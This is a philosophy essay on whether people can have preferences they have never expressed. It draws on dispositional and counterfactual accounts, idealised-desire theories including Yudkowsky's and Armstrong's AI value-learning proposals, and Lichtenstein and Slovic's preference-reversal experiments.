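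Hausman answers that the psychological criticism misreads his view, though he admits that his wording encouraged the misreading. In his view, evaluations can come from habit, fear or whim, and economists don't need a general theory of how people form them. He accepts that post-war economists such as Samuelson played down anything subjective, but thinks they misdescribed their own discipline, which relies on preferences about results as well as choices. For example, a woman's vote in the last election helps predict how she will choose between two new candidates only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers.

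Angner may well be right about the daily work of economists, who can estimate the demand for bread without deciding what a preference is. But we can't tell from the formal assumptions whether Ana has an unexpressed want. Transitivity limits how her preferences fit together if she has them. Completeness implies that she has already ranked even medical treatments she has never heard of. To judge whether that is true of a real person, we need some account of what would make it true.

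### Ana, Ben and Chloe as mentalists see them

Ana has a preference on either kind of mentalism. She compared the two seats long ago, she still ranks the window higher, and this ranking will lead her to pick a window seat if she gets the chance. If she would want the aisle on a day when her knee hurt, her preference is as coarse as Thoma's liking for coffee, but that is no reason to deny she has it.

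Chloe has not compared the treatments before the doctor speaks, so she has not evaluated them. She evaluates them when she hears the survival rate and settles on the first treatment. Her evaluation may be hasty, and it would have gone the other way if she had heard the death rate, but it still counts as total under Hausman's clarification. According to Decancq, Hausman deliberately treats wording and other features of context as changing people's preferences, rather than as separate influences on choice. On this account, the doctor's wording gives Chloe a real preference that she did not have when she walked in.

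Functionalists also have trouble finding an earlier preference in Chloe. Something in her would already settle her choice under either description, but it would lead her to the first treatment under one wording and the second under the other, so it doesn't favour either treatment. If a preference between treatments has to favour one of them fairly steadily, she doesn't have one yet.

The two kinds of mentalism disagree about Ben, who has never compared a skydiving trip with anything. According to Thoma, philosophers who treat preferences as judgements usually hold that a person must have made the judgement at some point and still be able to recall it, though she need not have it in mind when she chooses. Ana meets this condition, but Ben does not. He is afraid of heights and knows that skydivers jump out of planes, so he would form the preference as soon as a friend mentioned the trip. Until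 then he has the distal preference and the belief, but has not combined them into a final preference.

If a preference is instead whatever plays the motivating role, Ben probably has one already. His fear will make him refuse once he believes someone is offering him a jump, just as Ana's ranking will make her pick the window once she believes the seat is free. Ben's fear will reliably make him turn down this trip however anyone describes it, as a preference against the trip would, even if a cautious functionalist could say that the fear is about heights in general and that he has no separate preference about skydiving. If the fear counts as a preference, a friend who foresees the refusal has discovered something Ben wants, whereas if preferences have to be judgements, the friend has only predicted a want that Ben will form later.

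Hausman may not require Ben to make a judgement before he can have a preference, although Thoma groups Hausman with the philosophers who do. In his 2024 essay, Hausman writes that calling preferences evaluations implies nothing about where they come from. He also discusses a choice he has never faced, between toast with marmalade and bran flakes. He says that if he is now disposed to choose the toast should he come to believe that he has the choice, that disposition is already a mental preference. By this standard, Ben already prefers a dinner to the skydiving trip if he would choose the dinner as soon as he believed that both were on offer.

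## Preferences as dispositions

Hausman allows that a disposition to choose the toast is already a preference, and Guala argues that such a disposition doesn't have to be mental. Guala describes preferences in economics as belief-dependent dispositions, a phrase he takes from Hausman's 2012 book. Something has a disposition because of what it would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and Ana could likewise prefer the window before anyone offers her a seat. This account seems to give a theory of unexpressed wants what it needs, but it makes it hard to say whether Ben already has a want or is only about to form one.

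### Circumstances, causal basis and behaviour

Guala stipulates that something has a disposition to do B in circumstances C when it has causal properties such that, if C occurs, it does B. He summarises this as

$$C\ [+\ \text{causal basis}] \rightarrow B.$$

For salt, C is contact with water and B is dissolving. The causal basis is whatever about salt makes it dissolve, which chemists explain by how it splits into ions. The brackets show that someone can use the disposition to explain and predict without describing the basis, just as a cook can know that salt is soluble without knowing any chemistry.

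For a preference, B is a choice, and C includes the person's beliefs as well as the situation. Tony, the diner from the pizzeria argument, goes to Vesuvio if he believes both restaurants are open. We can also use his preference to predict what he would do in situations that have never come up. For example, he would change his habits if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza.

Leaving out the basis makes a disposition less informative. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which doesn't explain how opium works. Similarly, saying that Tony prefers Vesuvio doesn't help us predict how a higher price would change his decision.

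Treating preferences as dispositions lets one description cover many mechanisms. Suppose that Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time, he remembered the illness and a gut feeling put him off. The second time, his stomach was calm, but he remembered being ill and decided against the pizza. By the third time, he had formed a habit and refused without thinking. Guala says that Tony has a single preference against pepperoni pizza throughout, although its causal basis was different each time. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. The dispositional view suits economists, who usually want to explain what large numbers of people do and would otherwise need a separate account of each person.

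If Tony's preference outlasts each of these mechanisms, it cannot be identical to any of them. The mechanisms change, but it remains true that something in him would lead him to refuse.

Psychologists can still study the mechanisms that produce preferences, and Guala treats this as a separate job. His example is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current situation, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. This part of the theory describes people's preferences, or how they are disposed to choose. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested what produces those preferences, with an informal account of how people simplify the options before comparing them.

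### The committee that prefers in a circle

Guala's main argument against mentalism is that two very different mechanisms can produce the same odd preferences. For example, a buyer might have to choose between three cars. X is the most comfortable, followed by Y and then Z. Z is the fastest, followed by X and then Y. Y has the best price, followed by Z and then X. To avoid the effort of weighing all this up, the buyer takes whichever car in a pair wins on two of the three features. She therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Her preferences are circular, and the explanation is psychological because they result from a mental shortcut.

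Now consider a university committee whose three members rank the candidates for a job as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

University rules require the committee to compare the candidates two at a time and decide by majority vote. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one. The committee's preferences run in a circle, as the car buyer's do, although each member's ranking is consistent. The members' opinions produce the circle only in combination with the voting rule. Describing the cars differently might help a confused buyer, but the way to fix the committee is to change its rules.

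The committee also has an unexpressed preference in Guala's sense. Before the meeting, the members' rankings and the rules determine that it would choose Smith over Jones, even if no member knows how the others will vote and nobody has made that judgement for the committee.

Economists regularly apply choice theory to things other than individual people. For example, Vince prefers holidays in the mountains and Margie prefers the sea, and their family spends half its holidays in each place. The even split is a preference of the household but not of either of them. Biologists have found that mice made to work for different types of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and that hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala assigns the job of explaining preferences to different fields: sociology for committees, engineering for robots,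 and psychology for humans.

### How the view differs from its rivals

Behaviourists have often liked dispositions because they can describe the circumstances and the behaviour without saying anything about what happens in between. Guala thinks this doesn't work for preferences, because the circumstances include beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. His view also differs from the claim that preferences are patterns in actual choices. A person can have a disposition that is never triggered, so Ana can prefer window seats even if she has never chosen one.

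Guala's disagreement with functionalists is narrower, because they accept that preferences are dispositions. Some of them also say that committees have mental states. Guala replies that this would be useful only if a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots, and he thinks such a science is unlikely. He also thinks functionalists miss what economists are arguing about, which is how much psychology to include in economic theories. These are good reasons for an economist to avoid the word "mental", but they make little difference to Ana, because Guala agrees that individual people's preferences usually have a psychological basis and sees no reason to deny that Tony's dislike of pepperoni is a psychological disposition.

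Hausman accepted part of this criticism in his 2024 essay. He concedes that committees, animals and robots can have belief-dependent dispositions, so his own account is less general because it covers only human preferences. He still holds that in people such a disposition is a mental preference.

The wider account also leaves out whether a person feels attracted to what she wants. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Ana is attracted to the window seat. A committee can be disposed to appoint Smith without feeling anything about him, and by his third refusal Tony may feel nothing about pepperoni. The distinction hardly matters for predicting choices, but it could matter a great deal to someone who thinks that a person's life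 goes better when she gets what she wants.

### Dispositions that never show themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions discusses a fragile vase that, if its owner is lucky, will stay fragile for centuries and never break. It seems that an object doesn't have to do anything in particular to have a disposition. The philosopher Nelson Goodman found this "ethereal", since two vases could sit on a shelf forever, behaving identically, and yet differ in what they would do if dropped.

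Guala's definition makes the difference between the vases less mysterious by requiring causal properties that a vase has now. One vase may be thin glass and the other steel. Wants can differ in the same way. Two passengers may both have sat wherever the airline put them, but Ana has a causal property that would lead her to choose the window, and the other passenger lacks it. Her preference can therefore exist before she expresses it, and would have existed even if she had never flown again.

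A disposition can also stay hidden when the occasion for it arises. A fragile glass can survive a blow if it is packed carefully enough. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, compare this with Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She correctly writes 1603 but feels that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer argue that she believed it all along and that panic masked the belief. In an earlier survey, most people said that examinees like Kate know the answer, but only a minority said that they believe it. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to make clear that they meant stored belief, people generally said that she did believe it. Their answers are evidence about how people use the word "believe", but the reasoning also applies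 to wants. If Ana is flustered at a check-in machine and presses "aisle" by mistake, she still prefers the window.

A vase can be fragile without ever cracking, but a person may not be able to have a want that has never shown itself. Alvarez (2017), in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, points out that philosophers often just assume that what is true of physical dispositions is also true of beliefs, desires and character traits. In *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, she argues that desires differ from the dispositions of inanimate things. Atheist Ethicist's *Desires 2008* (2018) quotes her thesis that a person has a desire at a given time only if it has shown itself in some way by then.

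Alvarez thinks a desire can show itself in ways other than action. If a private wish is enough, Ana's want counts as a desire, because she has often wished for the window seat without anyone else being able to tell. Ben has never had a thought or feeling about skydiving, so he has no desire about it yet. One might object that something in Ana must have produced her first wish for a window seat, and that whatever produced it was already the desire. Alvarez could answer that it was only a readiness to form the desire.

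### Having a want and being ready to form one

Robert Audi drew the matching distinction for beliefs in his 1994 article *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A dispositional belief, like a standing desire, is one the person already holds, while a disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief she does not yet hold. In his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher H. H. Price illustrated dispositional belief with his own long-held belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC. He only had to remember it to bring it to mind, whereas someone who is merely disposed to believe something has to make up her mind.

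Physical things show the same difference between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire it. A fired clay pot is fragile. A lump of wet clay only dents when it falls, so it isn't fragile, but it is disposed to become fragile because it would if a potter shaped and fired it.

The same distinction applies to wants. Ana is like Price with his date, because she formed her preference long ago and only has to recall it. Ben seems more like the clay, because he has to form his preference when a friend mentions the trip. But Guala's schema by itself doesn't distinguish them. Each has causal properties that would lead them to make a certain choice if they learned that the options were available, and the brackets don't show that Ana's properties include a ranking she has already made while Ben's do not.

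Not everyone would put Ben with the clay, because many philosophers accept that people can believe things they have never considered. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Most people have never thought about it, but they would agree at once, so one may want to say that they tacitly believed it. Rose and Schaffer similarly say that adults know, and therefore believe, many simple truths of arithmetic that they have never considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, one proposal is that a person implicitly believes whatever she could quickly derive from her explicit beliefs. Someone who explicitly believes that there are eight planets would then implicitly believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

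Ben could swiftly work out that he would rather have dinner than jump out of a plane, so by this standard he already prefers the dinner. But the entry notes that swiftness comes in degrees. Ben might also settle on one of two pension plans after an afternoon with a calculator, and there is no obvious cutoff between a second and an afternoon that separates the preferences he already has from those he would have to form.

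Preferences are also harder to derive than numerical facts. If there are eight planets, it follows that there are fewer than nine. But someone who fears heights might still choose to skydive, because he cares more about the thrill or about impressing his friends. Deriving his preference from his fear requires weighing the fear against everything else he cares about.

### What is true of Ben and Chloe now

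Ben's preference today most plausibly comes from his fear of heights, his knowledge of what skydiving involves, and the fact that he wants nothing from a jump strongly enough to outweigh the fear. All three are true of him before anyone mentions the trip. His future refusal can't be the source of the preference, because it hasn't happened yet. When his friend mentions the trip, Ben learns that it is available but gains no new reason to refuse it.

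This suggests a limit on which circumstances a dispositional account should allow. Imagine a man who has never heard an opera but would come to love it after ten evenings at the opera house. He has causal properties that would lead him, after those evenings, to choose opera over the cinema. If C can include the ten evenings, he already prefers opera, which is absurd because the evenings would change what he likes. A better rule is that C may include learning what the options are, but not acquiring the deciding motive. This rule allows Ben's case but excludes the opera lover's, since his motive would come from the ten evenings.

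Passing the test does not prove that Ben has a separate preference about skydiving. Someone who follows Audi can say instead that Ben has a standing want to avoid heights and is disposed to form the more specific preference from it. This description seems more careful because it attributes to him only what he already has. It still allows a friend choosing a present to say truthfully that a skydiving trip would go against something Ben wants now.

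A looser dispositional account allows for in-between cases. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways. When a person has only some of the cluster, it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. If preferences are like this, Ana has nearly the whole cluster, since she would pick the window, enjoy it, and be disappointed with the aisle. Ben has only part of it. He would refuse the trip and dread it if someone insisted, but he doesn't daydream about other presents or worry that his friends are planning a jump.

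Chloe is disposed to choose a different treatment under each wording, so functionalists have trouble finding an earlier preference in her. These dispositions are real and rest on something about how she reacts to words, so she has more than the capacity any adult has to form preferences.

An economist could still attribute a preference to Chloe by specifying the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions notes that everyday words such as "soluble" don't state the circumstances they depend on, and that people usually supply them without thinking. If every doctor in Chloe's town quoted survival rates, "Chloe prefers the first treatment" would correctly predict her choice there. But it would stop being true if she saw a doctor in the next town who quoted death rates, even though nothing in her had changed. She favours the first treatment at home because of how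 the local doctors talk, and she herself is disposed only to form whichever preference a doctor's wording favours.

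## Preferences as what a person would choose if asked

Chloe's apparent preference changes from one town to the next because the local doctors make different offers. Someone who wants to define preferences without looking inside people might therefore start from the offer itself:

> S prefers x to y if and only if S would choose x if offered both.

The second half of this definition is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something else happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals notes that the name is slightly misleading, because the "if" part can be true. The definition therefore covers real offers as well as imaginary ones.

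This definition covers preferences that a record of past choices would miss. Ana would take the window seat, so she prefers it, although no airline has ever let her choose. Ben would take a dinner over a skydiving trip, so he prefers the dinner, although he has never thought about either. A voter can prefer one candidate's victory, as long as we can make sense of someone offering her a choice of election results. A person who is indifferent between two options would also have to take one, so the definition needs a small addition. We can say that a person strictly prefers x to y only if she would still choose x when y came with a penny.

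### Offers that change what the person wants

Suppose a woman would love a surprise party. If her husband offers her a choice between a surprise party and a quiet dinner, the party can no longer be a surprise, so she picks the dinner. By the definition, she prefers the dinner, even though she would rather have a surprise party. A purer case is a houseguest who wants above all not to be asked anything. He would rather his host brought him some tea without asking, but she can't offer him "no questions" without asking him a question.

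An offer can also create a want. A man with no interest in chairing his residents' association might accept the job if his neighbours offered it, because the offer would flatter him. The definition implies that he has preferred the job all along.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, and in 1978 Robert Shope found it in many areas of philosophy. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes it as overlooking a tension between what a philosopher is defining and the conditional used to define it. Here, asking the person would disturb the want that the definition is supposed to describe.

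The same problem arises for physical dispositions. C. B. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, attached to a wire. On one setting, the wire is dead, but the machine makes it live the moment a conductor touches it. On the reverse setting, the wire is live, but the machine cuts it off at the first touch, as a fast circuit breaker could. If "live" means "would conduct if touched", the dead wire counts as live and the live wire as dead. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone put it to the test. He also imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to harden a fragile glass if anything strikes it. The glass would not break, but it is as fragile as the others from its production line because it is exactly like them.

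Ana could be like that glass. Suppose she travels with a friend who would talk her out of the window seat before she could answer anyone who offered her a seat. If offered one, she would not choose the window seat, but she still prefers it until the friend speaks.

Lewis repairs the analysis of dispositions by adding the causal basis to it. Applied to preferences, his repair gives:

> S prefers x to y at a given time if and only if S has some intrinsic property B at that time that meets two conditions. If someone offered S a choice between x and y, and S kept B long enough to choose, the offer and B would together cause S to choose x. In that case, no other intrinsic property of S would help cause the choice.

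This gives the right answer for Ana, because she would pick the window if her liking for it survived the conversation. The last clause excludes things that lack a disposition but would gain it during the test. Lewis's example is a glass that has half of what it needs to be fragile and would acquire the other half when struck. The glass would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile beforehand.

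It is harder to say whether that clause excludes the flattered neighbour. He would gain his interest in the job after the offer, like the missing half of the glass's fragility. But his vanity was there beforehand, and because of it the offer would lead to the interest, much as a blow to a glass leads to tiny cracks and then to a break. Ben's fear was also there beforehand, but it is a fear of skydiving, whereas the neighbour's vanity is about being asked.

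This difference matters because Lewis also accepts that, under his repaired definition, one thing can have opposite dispositions at the same time, one of them finkish. A teenager might love music but rebel against whatever his parents suggest. If they offered him lessons, his love of music would lead him to accept if it survived the offer, and his rebelliousness would lead him to refuse. The repaired definition then implies that he prefers having lessons to not having them, and also the reverse. Lewis finds this kind of result surprising but harmless for a glass. For strict preference it is a contradiction, because by definition a person can't strictly prefer each of two options to the other. The natural fix is to count only motives that concern the options themselves, but applying it requires knowing the teenager's motives.

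Lewis's repair doesn't help with the surprise party, because the offer would spoil the party without changing the woman's liking for surprises. We could instead imagine her choosing what will happen on some evening next month and then forgetting that she had chosen. She would pick the party, and the houseguest, choosing in the same way, would pick tea without questions. This seems to give the right answers, but it replaces an ordinary choice with something more like advice to a later self.

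### Different ways of making the same offer

Whether Chloe "would choose the first treatment if offered both" depends on how the doctor words the offer.

In the standard theory, which Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed, we evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible situations that make its "if" part true but are otherwise most like the actual situation. In those situations, Chloe's own doctor keeps the same habits, so her preference still depends on which town she is in.

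Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt because of the brother, so Lewis concludes that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, part of what looks like Chloe's preference for the first treatment belongs to her doctor.

If we look only at Chloe's intrinsic properties, the doctor is no longer a problem, but she still has two opposite responses. A defender of the definition can say that we just need to specify the offer better. Lewis makes a similar point about poison. We might define poison as something that kills people who swallow it. We should add "without the antidote", but this corrects our definition of poison, not our account of dispositions in general. Perhaps the concept of preference also includes a particular kind of offer.

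One candidate is an offer that gives both figures: out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. Chloe might then choose consistently, but the order of the figures might still sway her. Even a consistent answer would come from her weighing the treatments for the first time.

A better test is whether a person would make the same choice under every accurate wording. Ana and Ben pass this test and Chloe fails, so she has no preference between the treatments, which seems right. But taken literally, the test is too strict. An airline could accurately describe the window seat as the one you can't leave without waking two strangers, and that might put Ana off. The test has to allow the choice to change under a few odd wordings, so some people will be borderline cases. How often wording reverses real choices is an empirical question, and when it does, we also have to decide how to combine the conflicting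 answers.

Thoma can count each wording of an offer as a separate option, so she would not look for a privileged one. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023) she recommends first describing the pattern in people's choices and only then asking what mental states explain it. A hospital planning how many beds it needs could use this method to predict very well how many patients will take the first treatment, but it still wouldn't know whether Chloe wants one treatment more than the other.

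### Choices that are a matter of chance

Even a fully specified offer may not settle what someone would choose. Suppose nothing about a man or his surroundings determines whether he would take coffee or tea, and the chance that he would take coffee is 0.7.

On Lewis's theory, the man takes coffee in some of the closest situations and tea in others. So it is false that he would take coffee and false that he would take tea, although he might take either. By the definition, he has no preference. Stalnaker assumes that a single situation is the closest, even if nothing settles which one it is. The man takes one drink or the other in each candidate, so it is true that either he would take coffee or he would take tea. But neither half of that claim is definitely true, so there is no settled answer to whether he prefers coffee.

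Both theories could give the same verdicts if the chance of coffee were 0.99. This raises a problem in Ana's case, because she presumably has a small chance of pressing the wrong button. Unless we can argue that such slips happen only in more remote situations, it won't be true that she would choose the window.

Theories of counterfactuals that start from probability allow more room for exceptions and uncertainty. Leitgeb (2012) bases the truth of a counterfactual on objective chances, so "she would choose the window" can be true despite rare exceptions. Edgington (2008) argues that a counterfactual judgement is a judgement about the second half on the supposition that the first is true, rather than an ordinary claim of fact. Such judgements are often uncertain. On her view, we should be 70 per cent confident that the man takes coffee, supposing someone offers him both drinks, and this doesn't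 require a hidden fact about which drink he would take.

We could then say that the fact about the man is the probability itself. This preserves the difference between 0.7 and 0.99, and it suits the reward models that AI companies use. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.7 means that coffee's score is about 0.85 higher than the alternative's.

However, very different people can produce the same probability. The man might always mildly prefer coffee but choose a little erratically, or he might strongly prefer coffee on most days and tea on the rest. If Chloe's doctor picked his wording at random and quoted the survival rate 70 per cent of the time, her chance of choosing the first treatment would also be 0.7, but that number would reflect the doctor's habits.

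It is also hard to turn the probabilities back into a ranking. Suppose the man wakes up in one of three equally likely moods, and in those moods he ranks coffee, tea and juice in the three orders that Guala's committee members gave to Smith, Jones and Brown. He would choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each with probability 2/3. If we say he prefers whatever he would choose with a probability above 0.6, his preferences run in a circle. Raising the threshold to 0.7 prevents this, but four drinks and four moods can produce a circle in which every probability is 3/4. With n drinks and n moods, each probability can be (n − 1)/n, so any threshold below 1 allows circles when there are enough drinks and moods.

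### Hausman's argument that hypothetical choices are mental

Hausman thinks that the counterfactual definition was never a real alternative to mentalism. His argument, which he illustrates with the choice between toast and bran flakes, has four steps:

1. A hypothetical choice is not a choice. To say that he would choose the toast is to predict what he would do.
2. To make that prediction, we have to suppose that he is now disposed to choose the toast if he comes to believe that he can have either.
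3. A disposition to choose that depends on a belief in this way is a mental preference.
4. Anyone who identifies preferences with hypothetical choices has therefore already attributed mental preferences to people.

Something about a glass must make it true that it would break if dropped, even if nobody has ever thought about that glass. So the objection that a counterfactual is different from a prediction does little to undermine the first step. The cases of finkish dispositions also led us to include a present property, B, in the definition of preference. With B, the counterfactual definition is very close to Guala's view that preferences are dispositions, so Hausman is right that hypothetical choices aren't enough on their own.

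The third step is weaker. Hausman concedes that committees and robots can have such dispositions without having minds. Even in people, B can be mental without being a preference between the two options. Thoma's liking for coffee was much less specific than the options her flatmate ranked. Ben's case is similar, because the counterfactual about him concerns a particular trip and a particular dinner, while the state that makes it true is a fear of heights.

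Lewis leaves open whether a glass's fragility is the structure that would make it break or the more general property of having some such structure. The two sides here disagree about the same question for preferences. If a preference is like the structure, Ben's preference is a state of mind. If it is like the more general property, his preference is the fact that something in him would lead him to choose the dinner, which could also be true of a robot. The second view makes it less clear how a preference can cause a choice. Lewis tentatively answers that a single event can be an instance of both properties, so we don't have to pick one as the cause.

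### Choosing with full information

What people would choose also depends on their mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. To deal with such mistakes, many philosophers consider what people would want if they were better informed. They usually offer this as an account of what is good for someone, but Sobel also connects it with what we "really want".

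In Henry Sidgwick's classic version, as Robertson quotes it, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and could adequately imagine, all the consequences of everything he could do. On a natural reading, this commits the conditional fallacy, because someone who already knew everything would not want more information, even though learning something can be good for an ignorant person.

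In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed self is now an adviser, who can recommend a trip to the library without wanting to go there himself. Sobel illustrates the advantage with a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want again. An adviser who has tried it won't want more, but can recommend it to a self who hasn't.

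Sobel nevertheless argued in 1994 that nobody could be informed enough to do this job, because some experiences exclude others. For example, an adviser can't try all of a person's possible first kisses to learn what each would be like, because after one kiss the next is no longer a first. If the adviser forgot each life before sampling another, she would have verdicts from many points of view and no obvious way to combine them.

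Connie Rosati objects that the fully informed adviser may no longer be the same sort of person as the one being advised. She holds, according to a review by Norlin (1995), that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. Learning everything could change a person's motives so much that the informed self's judgements would have no authority over the original. Beaulieu replies in the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) that people's present motives include ideals about what kind of person to become. A woman who wishes she were more patient already has a reason to listen to a more patient version of herself. This reply works only for changes that a person's present ideals favour.

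David Enoch doubts that people who think our desires determine what is good for us have any reason to idealise those desires. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Enoch thinks that improving people's desires similarly makes sense only if what is good for them doesn't depend on those desires.

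Sobel replies that there is a prior fact to get right, namely what each option would be like. To test which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester would have her rinse her mouth between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each and vary the order. The tester could do all this without knowing in advance which flavour ought to win. Sobel adds that informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, because a desire that depends on a mistake about something isn't fully a desire for the thing as it really is.

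This is a good answer to Enoch, but it doesn't show that the person had the informed desire before she was informed. In some cases she probably had something close to it. The woman who would call off the wedding presumably wanted a happy marriage all along, and the information corrects her view of how to get one. Sobel would love pineapple if he tried it but has no desire for it now. If he already wants to eat things he enjoys, he would learn by tasting pineapple that it is one of them, but his desire for pineapple in particular would still be new. The case for an earlier desire is weaker for the man who would come to love opera after ten evenings, since he may have no earlier want that opera would satisfy.

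Chloe's case shows why it matters whether she already had a preference to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to recover consistent preferences beneath them. They argue that this assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, a model they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic. If Chloe learned everything about both treatments and then settled on the first, we would know what she wants when well informed, but we could not infer that she had wanted it all along and that the wording had obscured this.

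### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, took idealisation much further in 2004. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

These changes affect a person's wants in different ways. Knowing more can correct a mistake, as it does for the woman with her sweetheart. Becoming more the person she wishes she were at least starts from a wish she already has. Growing up further with other people would give her new experiences and attachments, and would probably create wants, as ten evenings at the opera do. Yudkowsky tried to limit this by saying that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish. People might then welcome the resulting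 wants, but those wants would still be new.

A defender can say that an AI would use the procedure only to estimate what people value, and that the procedure need not define their values. The objections about authority then become worries about accuracy. But this defence makes the procedure like Enoch's watch. It can be accurate only if there is already a fact about what the person values, and in Chloe's case the dispute is over whether there is such a fact.

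### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, tries to change the person as little as possible. His *One-step hypothetical preferences* (2018) starts from standing preferences, which people rarely have in mind but could report at once if asked.

Armstrong imagines a short intervention, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television in the background. It leads the person to picture two states of affairs and judge one better. She doesn't have to say anything. The sign of her judgement shows which state she prefers, and its size shows how strongly. The intervention must be the first in some short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones haven't shifted her views. Nobody could try every possible intervention on a real person, so the AI has to estimate how she would react to each.

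Some of these questions are about familiar matters, but others, which Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals, raise something the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a surviving tribe. He describes this as the "very first tentative step" of Yudkowsky's extrapolation, because it shows the person a new problem without making her cleverer.

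Asking a person a question has to change her in some way, because she couldn't take it in or answer it if her mind stayed exactly as it was. Lewis makes the parallel point that a glass struck by a hammer would not break if everything about it were held fixed, because it could not bend or vibrate. The most we can ask is that the person keep the motives that decide her answer.

A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice they might have made differently. He replied "a bit of both". He expects answers to new questions to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar ones, depending on phrasing and timing. He also expects the contradictions to form a pattern that contains useful information.

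For Ana, the question would only bring to mind a preference she already has. Ben's question would be a one-step hypothetical, but his answer would come from his existing fear and stay the same however a friend worded the question. For Chloe, an accurate AI would predict that she would choose the first treatment after one question and the second after the other. The reader also worried that someone who gave an arbitrary answer might later invent reasons for it and stick to it. Armstrong replied that this hardly matters, because the AI would not ask most of the questions. That keeps the questioning from pushing Chloe into a view. But she would still form each predicted judgement only if someone asked her, and the doctor has not yet said anything.

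## Experiments on whether choosing creates preferences

Psychologists and economists have spent half a century studying how closely real people resemble the imaginary Chloe. Many of them think that people often construct preferences, which means they form a preference when they are asked a question, from whatever the question brings to mind. The main alternative is that people already have the preference but express it badly, because they are careless or the task is hard. People would sometimes contradict themselves under either explanation, as people who rate AI answers do, so a contradiction alone does little to show which is right. In the most useful experiments, researchers work out what pattern of contradictions a fixed preference would produce and then check whether people's answers fit it.

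### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If both answers express the same ranking, a person should put the higher price on the bet she chose.

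In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but they usually put a higher price on the riskier one, and 127 of them did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, was rare. The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when they went on to reverse.

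Lichtenstein and Slovic then asked whether random error could explain this. Suppose that p is the probability that a participant truly prefers the safer bet, and that she sometimes gives the wrong answer, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The results of the first experiment were:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
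| Chose the riskier bet | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

If random error were the whole story, the two error rates would cancel out and leave

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

The right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits. Setting p to one half comes closest, but that would make the two kinds of reversal equally common whatever the error rates, and one was about fourteen times as common as the other. The other two experiments gave 0.315 and 0.270, which are also above the maximum.

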